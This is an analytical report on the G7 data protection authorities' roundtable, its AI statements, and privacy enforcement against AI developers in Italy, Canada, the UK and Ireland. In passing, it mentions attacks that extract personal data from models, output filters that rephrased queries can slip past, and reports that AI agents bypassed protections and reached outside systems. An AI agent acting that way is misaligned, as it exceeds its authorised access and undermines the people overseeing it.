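# The influence of the G7 privacy regulators' roundtable on AI governance

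## What the roundtable is and what it has said about AI

The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities Roundtable is a yearly meeting of privacy regulators from the G7 countries (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada) and the European Union. It first met in 2021, and since 2023 its members have adopted joint statements on artificial intelligence. Each member is a data protection authority (DPA), an independent public body that enforces privacy law. DPAs handle complaints and investigate companies and government agencies, and many can impose fines or order an organization to stop using people's data. Their work covers AI because developers train models on huge amounts of text and images, much of it about identifiable people, and privacy law covered such data before most countries had any law on AI.

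### Members, hosts and working groups

The *G7-Roundtable* page of Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI, lists nine participants. Seven are national: the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, France's CNIL, the BfDI, Italy's Garante, Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The other two are from the EU: the chair of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national data protection authorities coordinate, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. The attendance list in the Canadian office's *Membership and outcomes* includes a tenth participant, the US Justice Department's Office of Privacy and Civil Liberties.

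No single privacy law covers all the roundtable's members. The French, German and Italian regulators enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and the ICO enforces the amended version that the UK kept after leaving the EU. Canada and Japan have their own laws. The FTC, a consumer protection and competition agency, regulates privacy largely through its power over unfair business practices and a federal law on children's data. A joint text has to fit all of these laws, which probably explains why so much of the wording is general.

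The roundtable grew out of "data free flow with trust", Japan's 2019 proposal to let data cross borders freely as long as privacy stays protected, and was not originally a forum on AI. G7 digital ministers announced a roadmap on the subject in April 2021, and the regulators first met that September, online, hosted by the UK. A year later in Bonn, they made the meetings permanent and annual, as the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Communiqué* (2022) records. The host changes with the G7 presidency, with meetings in Tokyo in 2023, Rome in 2024, Canada's capital region in 2025 and Paris in 2026. The FTC will chair the 2027 meeting in the United States, according to the CNIL's *Emerging technologies and the protection of children* (2026).

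Between meetings, three groups carry on the roundtable's work on data flows, emerging technologies and enforcement cooperation, which the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Communiqué* (2023) set out as its three "pillars". The emerging technologies group handles most of the AI work. The Canadian regulator led that group at first, and the ICO leads it now. The FTC and the Japanese regulator co-chair the enforcement group, whose first products, in 2023, were a contact list and a standard form for requesting information from another regulator.

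The action plan that the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities adopted in Tokyo is fairly typical of how much they commit to. They promised a reference document on the terminology of de-identification (altering data so that it no longer points to a particular person) and a case study on synthetic data, and they had published both by October 2024. On generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), they promised to collaborate, to contribute to discussions elsewhere and to "explore how best to protect privacy", but the plan names no output or deadline for that work.

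The roundtable is not based on a treaty. It cannot investigate a company, fine it or order it to do anything, and its members have no duty to follow the texts they adopt. The CNIL (2026) lists the roundtable's purposes as exchanging information, bringing the heads of the authorities together, and seeking common positions "as far as possible". The roundtable's statements are nonbinding, so a developer that ignores one breaks no law by doing so, though it may well be breaking the national law that the statement describes. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *G7 DPAs' Action Plan* (2024) includes a footnote, almost a disclaimer, stating that one of the FTC's five commissioners represented the agency in Rome.

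Members that want a firmer arrangement make bilateral agreements. The October 2024 communiqué lists three, one each between the ICO and its Japanese, German and EU-level counterparts (G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities, 2024). Canada's commissioner signed two more, with France and Japan, on the sidelines of a virtual meeting in December 2025 (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Commissioner Dufresne concludes G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities Roundtable*, 2025).

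### 2023: demands on developers

The regulators claimed a role in governing AI before ChatGPT existed. In the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Communique* (2021), they wrote that DPAs "must play a leading role", asked for the staff and money to do it, and called for "red lines" against AI systems incompatible with fundamental rights. The Garante drafted a similar passage for the Bonn communiqué the next year. Both passages were part of longer documents that mostly dealt with other subjects. In *G7 DPAs define priorities for the coming year*, Marc Schlegel of the BfDI identifies the Tokyo text of June 2023 as the roundtable's first separate paper on AI.

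The shortest and probably most important paragraph of the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on Generative AI* (2023) says that "current law applies" to generative AI products and uses, even while governments write new rules for AI. Developers therefore could not treat the years before an AI law as a legal gap. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, said more bluntly the day after the meeting that "AI is not a law-free zone," at an event described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Japan Privacy Symposium*.

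The regulators then set out eight areas of concern:

- **Legal authority.** A developer needs a lawful ground for using personal information at three points: in the data that train and test the model, in users' exchanges with it, and in what it produces. Children's data need particular care.
- **Security.** Attackers may "invert" a model, which means querying it in ways that bring back personal information from its training data. They may also try to disable its privacy protections.
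- **Accuracy and fairness.** Personal information that a model generates should be correct and current, and should not have discriminatory or unlawful effects.
- **Transparency.** People should be able to learn how a tool works, above all where it helps to make decisions about them.
- **Technical documentation.** Developers should keep records across the whole development cycle, so that someone can check their compliance.
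- **Individual rights.** People should be able to see, correct and erase their information, and to refuse significant decisions that a machine makes alone.
- **Accountability.** Responsibility should be clear along the supply chain, especially where one model builds on another.
- **Limits on collection.** Developers should gather only the personal data that a given task needs.

The point about accountability concerns what the AI industry calls foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many uses. The nearest term in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, is "general-purpose AI model". Frontier AI means the most capable foundation models at a given time, together with the systems that run on them. The Tokyo statement uses neither "foundation model" nor "frontier AI", and its concerns apply equally to a modest chatbot and the most powerful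 model on the market. Those concerns all relate to personal data. Even the paragraph on security covers only leaks of personal information and attacks on privacy safeguards, not what else a capable model might help an attacker do.

The regulators ask developers and providers for "privacy by design", the practice of building privacy protection into a product from the first design decisions onward. They want developers to record their choices in a privacy impact assessment, a written analysis of how a product could affect people's privacy, and to make sure that businesses deploying their systems can meet their own obligations. The regulators write that developers "should" design for privacy but "must" comply with existing laws and the data protection principles that apply to them. The "must" refers to duties that already existed, so the statement creates no new obligations. The members cite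 Italy's temporary suspension of ChatGPT, which the Garante had ordered about three months earlier, as an example of why close attention to a regulator is worthwhile.

### 2024: a claim to a role

At the Tokyo symposium, Canada's commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, said that DPAs needed to be "front and center" in AI governance. Sixteen months later, this became the main theme in Rome. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on the Role of Data Protection Authorities in Fostering Trustworthy AI* (2024) is addressed mainly to lawmakers, who were then deciding which agencies would enforce new AI rules. The members argue that governments must include DPAs by design in the bodies that govern AI, just as developers must build data protection into AI by design.

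They give five reasons. DPAs already put human rights and the individual at the center of their work. The principles that many of them apply every day (fairness, accountability, transparency, security) can carry over into wider AI rules. DPAs already supervise personal data, a core component of AI development. They can examine a system both during development and after release, so they can deal with problems at their source. Finally, DPAs have long experience with data-driven processing. The members also call on policymakers to give DPAs "adequate human and financial resources", which they first requested in 2021.

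The reasons are not equally strong. Experience is easy to document, and the members list work on facial recognition, tax evasion, employee data and education. The claim that they catch problems before a technology spreads is harder to reconcile with their own 2023 example, since the Garante acted against ChatGPT when it was already on the market. The case depends mostly on the point about personal data, which gives DPAs a strong claim to a role where a model contains or uses such data, but a much weaker one where the danger lies elsewhere. The statement did not oblige lawmakers to grant them that role.

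Two of the argument's supports have since weakened. To show that governments were turning privacy principles into law, the members pointed to three instruments: the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the EU AI Act, and the US president's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The order was rescinded just over three months later, on January 20, 2025, according to NIST's page *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. It was the only American instrument of the three, but the damage to the argument is limited because the other two examples remain and no DPA drew its powers from the order. The IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* adds that agencies had already completed much of the work the order called for.

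The members had also stressed that DPAs act "in full independence". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the US Supreme Court held on June 29, 2026 that Congress may not require the president to have a specific cause for removing FTC commissioners. The case concerned Slaughter, the commissioner who had spoken in Tokyo. President Trump had fired her in March 2025, and Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the only explanation she received was a conflict with the administration's priorities. The FTC, which will host the roundtable in 2027, is therefore less independent than the members assumed in their 2024 text.

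The roundtable did not simply turn from developers to lawmakers, because a second AI text from Rome also makes requests of developers. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Statement on AI and Children* (2024) lists three dangers: opaque automated decisions about children, manipulation (by AI toys and companions, or through deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people), and the use of children's data to train models. Some of its requests to developers are more specific than anything in the Tokyo statement. For instance, if a model is likely to affect children, its developer should set and document limits on the training data it collects about them and on what the model may produce.

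### 2025 and 2026: sharing information

After Rome, AI became a minor topic in the joint texts. The only statement of June 2025, on responsible innovation and children (G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities, 2025), mentions AI once, in a remark about the generation now growing up. The authorities make a largely commercial argument that privacy creates trust, that trust leads people to adopt new products, and that a company that neglects privacy may lose its place in the market. Their practical advice is sound and familiar: check whether a product needs personal data at all, assess the risks and reassess them later, reduce them in the design, and make it easy for people to use their rights. They encourage companies to do this "even when they are not legally required". Digital Policy Alert's *G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities adopted statement on promoting responsible innovation*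 classes the statement as a set of voluntary principles.

By then the agenda included agentic AI, a newer kind of system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human supervision, often by operating other software. In the communiqué of the same meeting, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2025) assigned their emerging technologies group to share knowledge about it. That December, their action plan for 2026 listed agentic AI as a technology to watch, alongside smart glasses and cybersecurity (G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities, 2025).

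The Paris meeting produced one paragraph on AI agents, in the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Communiqué* (2026). In it, the members note the systems' autonomy, their complicated supply chains, and the shrinking human role in their decisions, and promise to "continue to share information". The paragraph makes no demands of developers and does not say how existing law applies to agents. The 2023 statement was useful because it did take a view on how existing law applied. A&O Shearman's *G7 data protection and privacy authorities discuss key data protection issues*, a law firm's summary, confirms that the meeting produced no joint statement on agents. The members did adopt texts on age checks and connected home devices, and they noted enforcement that some of them had already begun on deepfakes.

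A repository of enforcement cases may be the more useful result. Japan's regulator is building it so that members can look up each other's decisions, but its planned scope is modest. In June 2025 the members were designing a format for sharing information on "prospective or ongoing investigations" as well as finished ones. The December plan describes a repository of completed cases and mentions legal obstacles still to be settled, while the Paris communiqué describes a repository of public cases. The format may still cover more than the repository does. Public decisions can help a regulator learn from past cases, but they are much less help to two regulators pursuing a new case together.

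### Three tests of influence

Influence means that regulators or developers acted differently than they would have without the roundtable. This is hard to establish because each member has its own powers and uses them whether or not the group has met. A case has to pass three tests to count as influence.

1. **The change came after the statement.** Italy's suspension of ChatGPT fails at once. It came before the Tokyo meeting, and the influence, if there was any, ran from the Garante to the roundtable.
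2. **A document or a participant links the two.** A regulator might cite the statement in a decision, or a company might name it as a reason for changing a product. Similar wording is weak evidence, since the members took most of their principles from laws and guidelines that everyone in the field already knew.
3. **National law alone does not explain the change.** If a DPA had the power, the complaint and the motive to act anyway, the roundtable adds little to the explanation, even when the dates fit.

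The agreement between the ICO and the Japanese regulator nearly passes all three tests. In June 2023 the action plan called on members to consider new bilateral agreements, and the two regulators signed theirs that October. The 2024 communiqué presents it as part of the roundtable's work, and no national law required it. But four months is a short time to negotiate such an agreement, so the talks may have begun before the Tokyo meeting.

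## What regulators and developers did after the statements

The first regulatory cases about ChatGPT began before the roundtable adopted anything on generative AI. Italy's Garante suspended the service at the end of March 2023. In April, Canada's federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation into ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, and the EDPB set up a task force to coordinate its members' inquiries. That month the ICO also set out questions that developers and deployers needed to ask, according to the *Information Commissioner's Office response to the consultation series on generative AI*. The Tokyo statement came on June 21, so it cannot be why these regulators took up generative AI.

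The outcomes of the cases, including the fine in Italy, Canada's findings and the changes companies made in the UK and Ireland, all came after the Tokyo roundtable. They therefore meet the first test but have yet to meet the two harder ones.

### Italy: the changes came first

The Garante's order barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and the company responded by blocking ChatGPT there. The Garante then listed conditions for lifting the order, and by April 28, 2023, OpenAI had met enough of them to restore the service. OpenAI published a notice explaining to users and non-users how it used personal data to train its models. It gave people in Europe a form for objecting to that use and a way to ask it to delete false information about them. Users in Italy had to confirm that they were adults, or that they were at least 13 and had a parent's consent.

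These are among the clearest changes a privacy regulator has obtained from an AI developer, because ChatGPT stayed offline in Italy until OpenAI made them. But they came almost two months before the Tokyo meeting, so they fail the first test.

In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros. It found that the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a proper legal basis, had told people too little about it, had failed to report a data breach, and had no adequate age check. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy for the period. The finding on legal basis closely resembles the first concern in the Tokyo statement, but the Garante had already made the same point in its March 2023 order.

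On March 18, 2026, a court in Rome annulled the fine on jurisdictional grounds, without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law. Jurisdiction is a recurring problem under the GDPR, which assigns a company's cross-border cases to a single lead authority, the regulator in the country of its main EU establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when the Garante suspended ChatGPT, so any national regulator could act. By the time of the fine it had one in Ireland, and the Garante sent its file to the Irish regulator to pursue any continuing violations. The fine had looked like a precedent, but its annulment left unresolved how the GDPR applies to training.

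### Canada: similar concerns, older law

The Canadian case began with one person's complaint that OpenAI had used their information without consent. In May 2023 the federal office closed that complaint and started a broader investigation with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The four regulators interviewed OpenAI employees in San Francisco and tested ChatGPT in the federal office's laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024. They assessed only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation opened, and published their findings on May 6, 2026.

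The four regulators accepted that OpenAI had a legitimate purpose in building ChatGPT but objected to how it gathered the training data. More than 99 percent of the material for the first stage of training came from publicly accessible websites, including social media and discussion forums, where people write about their health and politics and sometimes spread falsehoods about each other. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) calls this collection "overbroad and therefore inappropriate". The regulators were less critical of OpenAI's use of conversations with ChatGPT, partly because the company had filtered out some identifying details before training on them.

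Five of the eight areas of concern in the Tokyo statement have a close match among the findings:

| Concern in the 2023 statement | Canadian finding on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | What OpenAI had in place |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | No valid consent for training on public web data (three regulators); poor records of how it had informed people or obtained any consent required (Quebec) | Reliance on implied consent |
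| Limits on collection | Too much personal data taken from websites and licensed sources | Removal of duplicates and some types of site, such as pornographic and dark-web ones |
| Accuracy | No assessment of the models' general accuracy about individuals; weak warnings (three regulators) | Some warnings; links to sources in some GPT-4 answers |
| Transparency | Unclear what kinds of personal data went into training, and from where (three regulators) | Privacy notices in plain language, mostly easy to find |
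| Individual rights | Inadequate means to see, correct and delete information | A tool for exporting account data; limited access to training data |

Canadian law explains the resemblance without the roundtable. Canada's federal privacy law dates from 2000 and is built on ten principles, including consent, limits on collection, accuracy, openness and individual access. Anyone who knew that law could have predicted most of the left-hand column and most of the middle one. Any influence may have run from Canada to the roundtable, because Canada's regulator initially led the roundtable's work on emerging technologies and had already opened its OpenAI investigation when the members met in Tokyo.

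Stronger evidence of the Tokyo statement's influence would be a finding on a point that the statement covers and Canadian law does not. The seven issues that the Canadian regulators set out to examine also do not fully match the statement's eight areas of concern. They leave out security, which the statement addresses separately, and include data retention and disposal, which is not one of the eight.

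The split over consent is better evidence, and it suggests that national law shaped the findings. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta regulators found that OpenAI needed express consent to train on users' conversations, because users would not have expected it and the conversations could include sensitive details. Quebec's regulator applied its own statute, which has specific rules on what a company must tell people. It found that OpenAI had properly informed users who had an account or the mobile app, but not those who used the free web version. It also found that the default setting should have kept everyone's conversations out of training. The four regulators worked together on the same evidence but reached different conclusions because their laws differ. A general statement by the G7 regulators is unlikely to have mattered more than those laws.

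The full text of the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) does not mention the roundtable when explaining why the regulators opened the case or what evidence they used. As reasons, the regulators cite the original complaint, the significant effect of generative AI on privacy and its relevance to all Canadians. Their evidence was OpenAI's submissions, the interviews, their own tests and, for context only, public sources.

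OpenAI disputed much of the outcome, arguing that it already complied with the laws in most respects and that the regulators lacked jurisdiction, partly because it had no staff or office in Canada before ChatGPT's release. The regulators rejected the challenge to their jurisdiction. OpenAI also described new privacy measures, which it had applied only to models later than GPT-4. The regulators considered whether those measures were adequate but did not test the newer models themselves. The federal office could not have ordered any of the changes because it can only make recommendations, though its three provincial partners can issue orders.

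### The UK: ten sets of commitments

The British case looks like better evidence of the roundtable's influence, at least by its dates. In 2025, after both the Tokyo and the Rome statements, the ICO set up a program to supervise developers of foundation models. Stan (2026) reports in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* that the ICO chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, their share of the UK market and their use of higher-risk training data. On October 8, 2026, the ICO announced that ten of them had changed how they handle personal data or had committed to do so: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. It paused its supervision of the eleventh, Elon Musk's xAI, after opening a formal investigation into the company's chatbot, Grok. That investigation was still going on in October.

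*Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) lists four things the ICO asks developers to do: identify a lawful basis for training on personal data, be meaningfully transparent about it, let people exercise their rights, and show that their safeguards materially reduce the risk. All four have counterparts in the Tokyo statement, but also in the UK's version of the GDPR, which the ICO enforced long before the statement.

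The announcement mixes changes that companies have made with changes they have only promised. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives an example of each. Anthropic has updated its privacy policy for non-users, whose data may be in its training sets, to explain the different purposes for which it uses personal data while developing a model. Apple has said it will add details about its training data and filters to its privacy documents, including its legitimate interests assessment, in which a company weighs its reasons for using data against the interests of the people concerned.

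Anyone can read Anthropic's new policy, but assessments like Apple's usually stay inside the company, so the public has to rely on the ICO to check that promise. The ICO says it is monitoring progress. Both examples improve what a company writes about its training, but neither removes anyone's data from a model.

Nine months earlier, the ICO had claimed results at Microsoft, LinkedIn and Meta. The ICO's *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) says its engagement improved transparency and security, and halted some data processing until the companies could meet their legal obligations. It adds that an estimated 18 million people will benefit, but that is the estimated number of people in the UK who use AI, many of whom may never use these products.

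The ICO took part in both this work and the roundtable, where it leads the group on emerging technologies, which partly satisfies the second test. The case fails the third test because the ICO had the powers and a reason to act regardless of what the G7 regulators were doing. It had been asking developers questions since April 2023, and in January 2024 it began a five-part consultation on how UK law applies to generative AI. Exchanges within the group may have helped it decide what to ask companies, but that kind of help is hard to see from outside.

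The UK has also gone further on AI agents than the roundtable, whose members promised in Paris only to keep sharing information. The ICO has questioned OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about recent tests and deployments, after reports that agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems. It also ran a six-week call for evidence, which closed on November 20, 2026. Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO took these steps on its own initiative, under British law.

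### Ireland: results without a seat

Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead authority for many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland, but it has no seat of its own at the roundtable. If membership made a large difference, members would probably have obtained more from developers than Ireland did, but it is not obvious that they have.

In June 2024 the commission asked Meta to delay a plan to train its models on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU, and Meta paused. The commission then asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models, which the board gave that December. Meta went ahead in May 2025 after making its notices clearer, simplifying the form for objecting and adding measures to remove identifying details. The commission required a report later that year on how effective these safeguards were.

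X, Elon Musk's social network, had already been using Europeans' public posts to train Grok. In August 2024 the commission went to Ireland's High Court to stop it, the first time it had used that power, and X suspended the processing within days. The case ended in September, when X agreed to make its undertaking permanent. The undertaking covers only posts that X collected from EU users between May 7 and August 1, 2024. In April 2025 the commission opened a formal inquiry into the use of Europeans' posts to train Grok.

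The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary form of supervision, separate from its formal inquiries, in which companies discuss products with the regulator before launching them in Europe. The commission supervised AI products in this way from 2021 to 2025, so the practice is older than the roundtable's first paper on AI. The number of these discussions rose significantly, which the commission attributes partly to the rapid development of generative AI. The report's glossary has entries for the EDPB and its opinion on AI models but none for the roundtable, which is weak evidence that the Irish regulator looks to the EDPB for guidance rather than to the roundtable.

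The comparison is rough because the Irish regulator, as lead authority, has more occasions to act than most regulators. It also belongs to the EDPB, whose chair attends the roundtable, so ideas from the G7 meetings could have reached it indirectly. Still, the Irish results make it harder to argue that a regulator needed the roundtable to get changes from a major developer.

### Plenty of guidance, few sanctions

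European regulators have explained the law to AI developers far more often than they have punished them. The EDPB's task force published a report on ChatGPT in May 2024. The board itself issued an opinion on AI models that December and draft guidelines on web scraping, the automated copying of websites, in 2026. The ICO has published its consultation response and a set of expectations for developers, and it is preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

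The list of formal sanctions is much shorter, and Italy accounts for a good part of it. Besides fining OpenAI, the Garante blocked the Chinese developer DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, and a few months later it fined Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, 5 million euros. Most of what regulators have obtained from the large developers has come through negotiation, and it varies a great deal in how firmly it binds a company and how far anyone has checked it:

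| Kind of outcome | Example | What has been checked |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | OpenAI in Italy | A court reviewed and annulled it, without examining the alleged violations |
| Order | Suspension of ChatGPT in Italy | The Garante reviewed OpenAI's changes before letting the service return |
| Undertaking | X in Ireland | X gave it in court proceedings, which ended on that basis |
| Negotiated change | Meta in Ireland | The regulator reviewed Meta's plans and required a report on the safeguards |
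| Promise | Apple in the UK | The ICO is monitoring whether Apple delivers |

Sanctions are scarce partly because regulators have not settled some of the hardest legal questions. The GDPR generally bans the use of "special category" data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. Jameson points out in *Mind the gap* that none of those exceptions neatly fits the development of AI models. A developer that copies much of the web will almost certainly collect some of this data and often cannot tell which pages contain it until afterward.

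The EDPB's draft guidelines include a limited exception based on an EU court ruling about search engines. Stray sensitive data may fall outside the strict ban, case by case, if four conditions hold: the processing resembles what a search engine does, the developer did not mean to collect the data, it was hard to know in advance that such data would turn up, and the developer takes steps to keep it from spreading. The first condition may be the hardest to meet, because a search engine links to pages that other people wrote, while a chatbot composes its own answers.

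Deletion is just as difficult. Heaton (2026) notes in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* that the ICO accepts it has not solved how people can have their details removed from a model already trained on them. The ICO also acknowledges that current training practices "present technical challenges" for compliance with UK data protection law, and it has taken the matter to the government. In Tokyo the ICO joined the other members in saying that current law applies to generative AI. It has not withdrawn that view, but now says regulators, industry and government will have to work together before developers can fully comply.

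## Can privacy law govern frontier AI?

Critics who doubt that privacy law can govern frontier AI point to problems with deletion. They also argue that the law misses some of the most severe risks, that investigations take too long, and that compliance slows development. The criticisms about deletion and severe risks concern privacy law itself, and would be just as strong if the G7 regulators had never met. The criticisms about investigations and compliance are partly about the roundtable too.

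### Scope: risks without personal data

The argument about scope is that privacy law covers the processing of personal data (information about an identifiable person), but some severe AI risks involve no such data. If both claims are true, a privacy regulator has no power over those risks, however capable the model is.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives a recent example of this from cryptography. It describes an attack that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found on HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving who sent a message). HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The model worked from published papers and ran its own computations, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. After about 60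 hours and roughly $100,000 in computing costs, it had found an unexploited symmetry in HAWK's mathematical structure. For a small version of the scheme, this cut the expected work needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to break, and nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack put no one's data at risk. A similar flaw in a widely used scheme could expose many people's data.

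If the GDPR had covered all of this work, Anthropic would have needed a legal basis for any personal data in the model's training set, but a model trained with full respect for privacy could have found the same attack. The cryptography papers carried their authors' names, which are personal data, but the resulting duties protect the authors and are unrelated to the strength of HAWK. An impact assessment would have examined how the processing could affect those authors, and the duty to report a breach begins only once someone's personal data has been compromised.

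The duty to keep personal data secure comes closest to governing frontier AI. If a bank had been using HAWK to protect customer records, it would have had to replace or strengthen the scheme. But that duty would have fallen on the bank, not on Anthropic, whose model found the weakness. No privacy duty would have governed whether Anthropic ran the experiment or when it published the result. Anthropic instead followed the customs of security research, telling HAWK's designers in June and publishing in late July.

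The best reply is that regulators can still reach the same developers in other ways. The ICO has been supervising how companies including Anthropic use training data. Privacy law also covers AI agents. Skadden's *UK Regulator to Agentic AI Developers and Deployers* (2026) lists security, accuracy, transparency and limits on data among the duties the ICO applies to them. An agent that breaks into another organization's systems will often find personal data there, which gives a privacy regulator a reason to investigate. Records that a developer keeps for a privacy regulator may also help other agencies examine the same model.

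This reply works for risks that overlap with personal data, as many cyberattacks do, but not for HAWK. If a regulator halted a model's training over privacy violations, it would also halt the model's progress in codebreaking, but only as a side effect, and a court would probably overturn an order that used privacy law as a pretext. The ICO accepts a similar limit, saying that it cannot give guidance on legal requirements outside data protection and information law, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publish outcome report on AI consultation series*. Combining the privacy powers of the roundtable's members would not help, since none of those powers covers the risk. The FTC is a partial exception, because its consumer protection powers extend beyond personal data.

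### Fit: scraped data and trained weights

Privacy law gives people rights over information about them, and those rights work best when a company knows whose data it holds and can find it. A bank can ask a customer for consent, correct an address and delete a closed account, but a developer that trains a model on web data usually cannot do the equivalent for the people whose information the data contains.

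Developers can rarely rely on consent, because they have no contact with most of the people whose details appear in the pages they copy and often cannot tell who they are. Developers in Europe therefore tend to rely on "legitimate interest", a ground in the GDPR that allows processing without consent. The company must have a lawful purpose and need the data for it, and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. People can object, but only if they know that a developer has their data. Objecting after training has little effect, and ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls the right to object "largely theoretical" once the data is in a trained model.

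Personal data is difficult to delete from a trained model because it has no known location in the model's weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output. During training, a program repeatedly gives the model a piece of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Each web page affects many weights, which are also shaped by a huge number of other pages.

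The surest way to erase a person's data from a model is to remove it from the training set and retrain the model from scratch, which is far too expensive to do for each request. Researchers have developed cheaper "unlearning" methods, which adjust the model's weights until it stops producing certain information. It is hard to prove that these methods remove the information rather than just make it harder to extract.

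Developers can more easily block outputs with a filter that checks the user's question and the model's answer and stops the reply if either contains, for example, a particular name. This is quick, and it may satisfy someone whose main worry is what strangers can read about them. But the weights stay the same. A differently worded question may get past the filter, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without it. A filter can also block harmless answers about another person with the same name, and the developer has to keep the name on a list to block it. Correcting a false claim is also difficult because the model has no stored sentence for the developer to fix, and it may make a different false claim in its next answer.

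Defenders of privacy law answer that a company cannot excuse itself by building a system that makes people's rights hard to honor. The ICO took this view in 2024, when it said there was no "AI exemption" from data protection law and that a common practice does not necessarily meet people's reasonable expectations. Before training, developers still have the data in ordinary files, so they can filter out sites full of personal details, remove identifying information and give people time to object. This answer is convincing for future models, but it does much less for people whose data is in an existing one.

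Some legal scholars think the problem is deeper. *How the Legal Basis for AI Training Is Framed in Data Protection*, an analysis on the website of the vendor Captain Compliance, argues that consent is now mostly rhetorical and that companies can name a legal basis without doing much to control risk. It proposes separate training rules for different sectors, which would need new legislation.

### Whether a model contains personal data

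Regulators also disagree about whether the right to deletion applies to a model's weights. It applies only if the weights contain personal data.

Hamburg's data protection authority, one of Germany's state regulators, argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data. Such a model breaks text into fragments of words and learns mathematical relationships between them, and the authority did not consider these information about a particular person. On this view, people have rights over the training data and over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself.

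The EDPB rejected a general answer that December in its Opinion 28/2024, which has regulators decide case by case. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract the data of people in the training set or that a user could obtain such data through queries, even by accident. A regulator has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The developer needs documentation to support a claim that its model is anonymous.

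The ICO seems closer to the EDPB. In its 2024 consultation response, the ICO said that models "can themselves have data protection implications". Jameson notes that its October 2026 expectations cover models and personal data as one of five topics. The ICO has also admitted that deletion from trained models is still unsolved, which implies that models can contain personal data.

| Regulator | Does a model contain personal data? | Does the right to deletion reach the weights? | Can unlawful training make later use of the model unlawful? |
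|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg (2024) | No | No, only training data, inputs and outputs | No |
| EDPB (2024) | Sometimes, depending on how likely extraction is | Yes, unless the model is anonymous | Possibly, unless the model is anonymous |
| ICO (2024 and 2026) | It can | Apparently yes, though no general method exists | Not covered in its 2024 response |

The last column matters to businesses that build on someone else's model. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, points out that the EDPB considered whether such a business could inherit liability for unlawful training, while the ICO did not.

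Hamburg is right that a model is not a database, but its general conclusion is hard to accept. Before its paper appeared, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early language model, by querying it. The EDPB's test handles such results better because it depends on what people can get out of a model. It also gives developers less certainty, since a new attack could turn an "anonymous" model into one that contains personal data.

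The Tokyo statement leans toward the EDPB's view, because it warns of attacks that recover personal information from training data. But it offers no test for deciding when a model contains such information.

### Speed: investigations that outlast models

Developers often replace their leading models within months, while a full investigation can take years, so regulators may end up describing a model that few people still use. The Canadian investigation lasted three years and assessed only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Capabilities can change greatly in that time. Anthropic says that in a single year, language models went from failing at the most basic ciphers to finding flaws that expert reviewers had missed.

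The criticism is fair for full investigations, but regulators have faster tools. The GDPR lets them impose a temporary ban on processing. In urgent cases, an authority other than a company's lead authority can also impose measures in its own country that last up to three months. ChatGPT went offline in Italy almost immediately after the Italian order, and X suspended its use of Europeans' posts within days of the Irish regulator's court action. Supervision can also bring changes without a formal finding, as it has in the UK.

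A slow finding can also remain useful, because companies often collect data for a new model in much the same way as for the previous one. A decision about how OpenAI gathered data for GPT-4 may still matter after GPT-4 is retired. Faster measures have drawbacks. Regulators issue urgent orders before they have tested all the evidence, and a negotiated change usually leaves the legal question open for the next developer.

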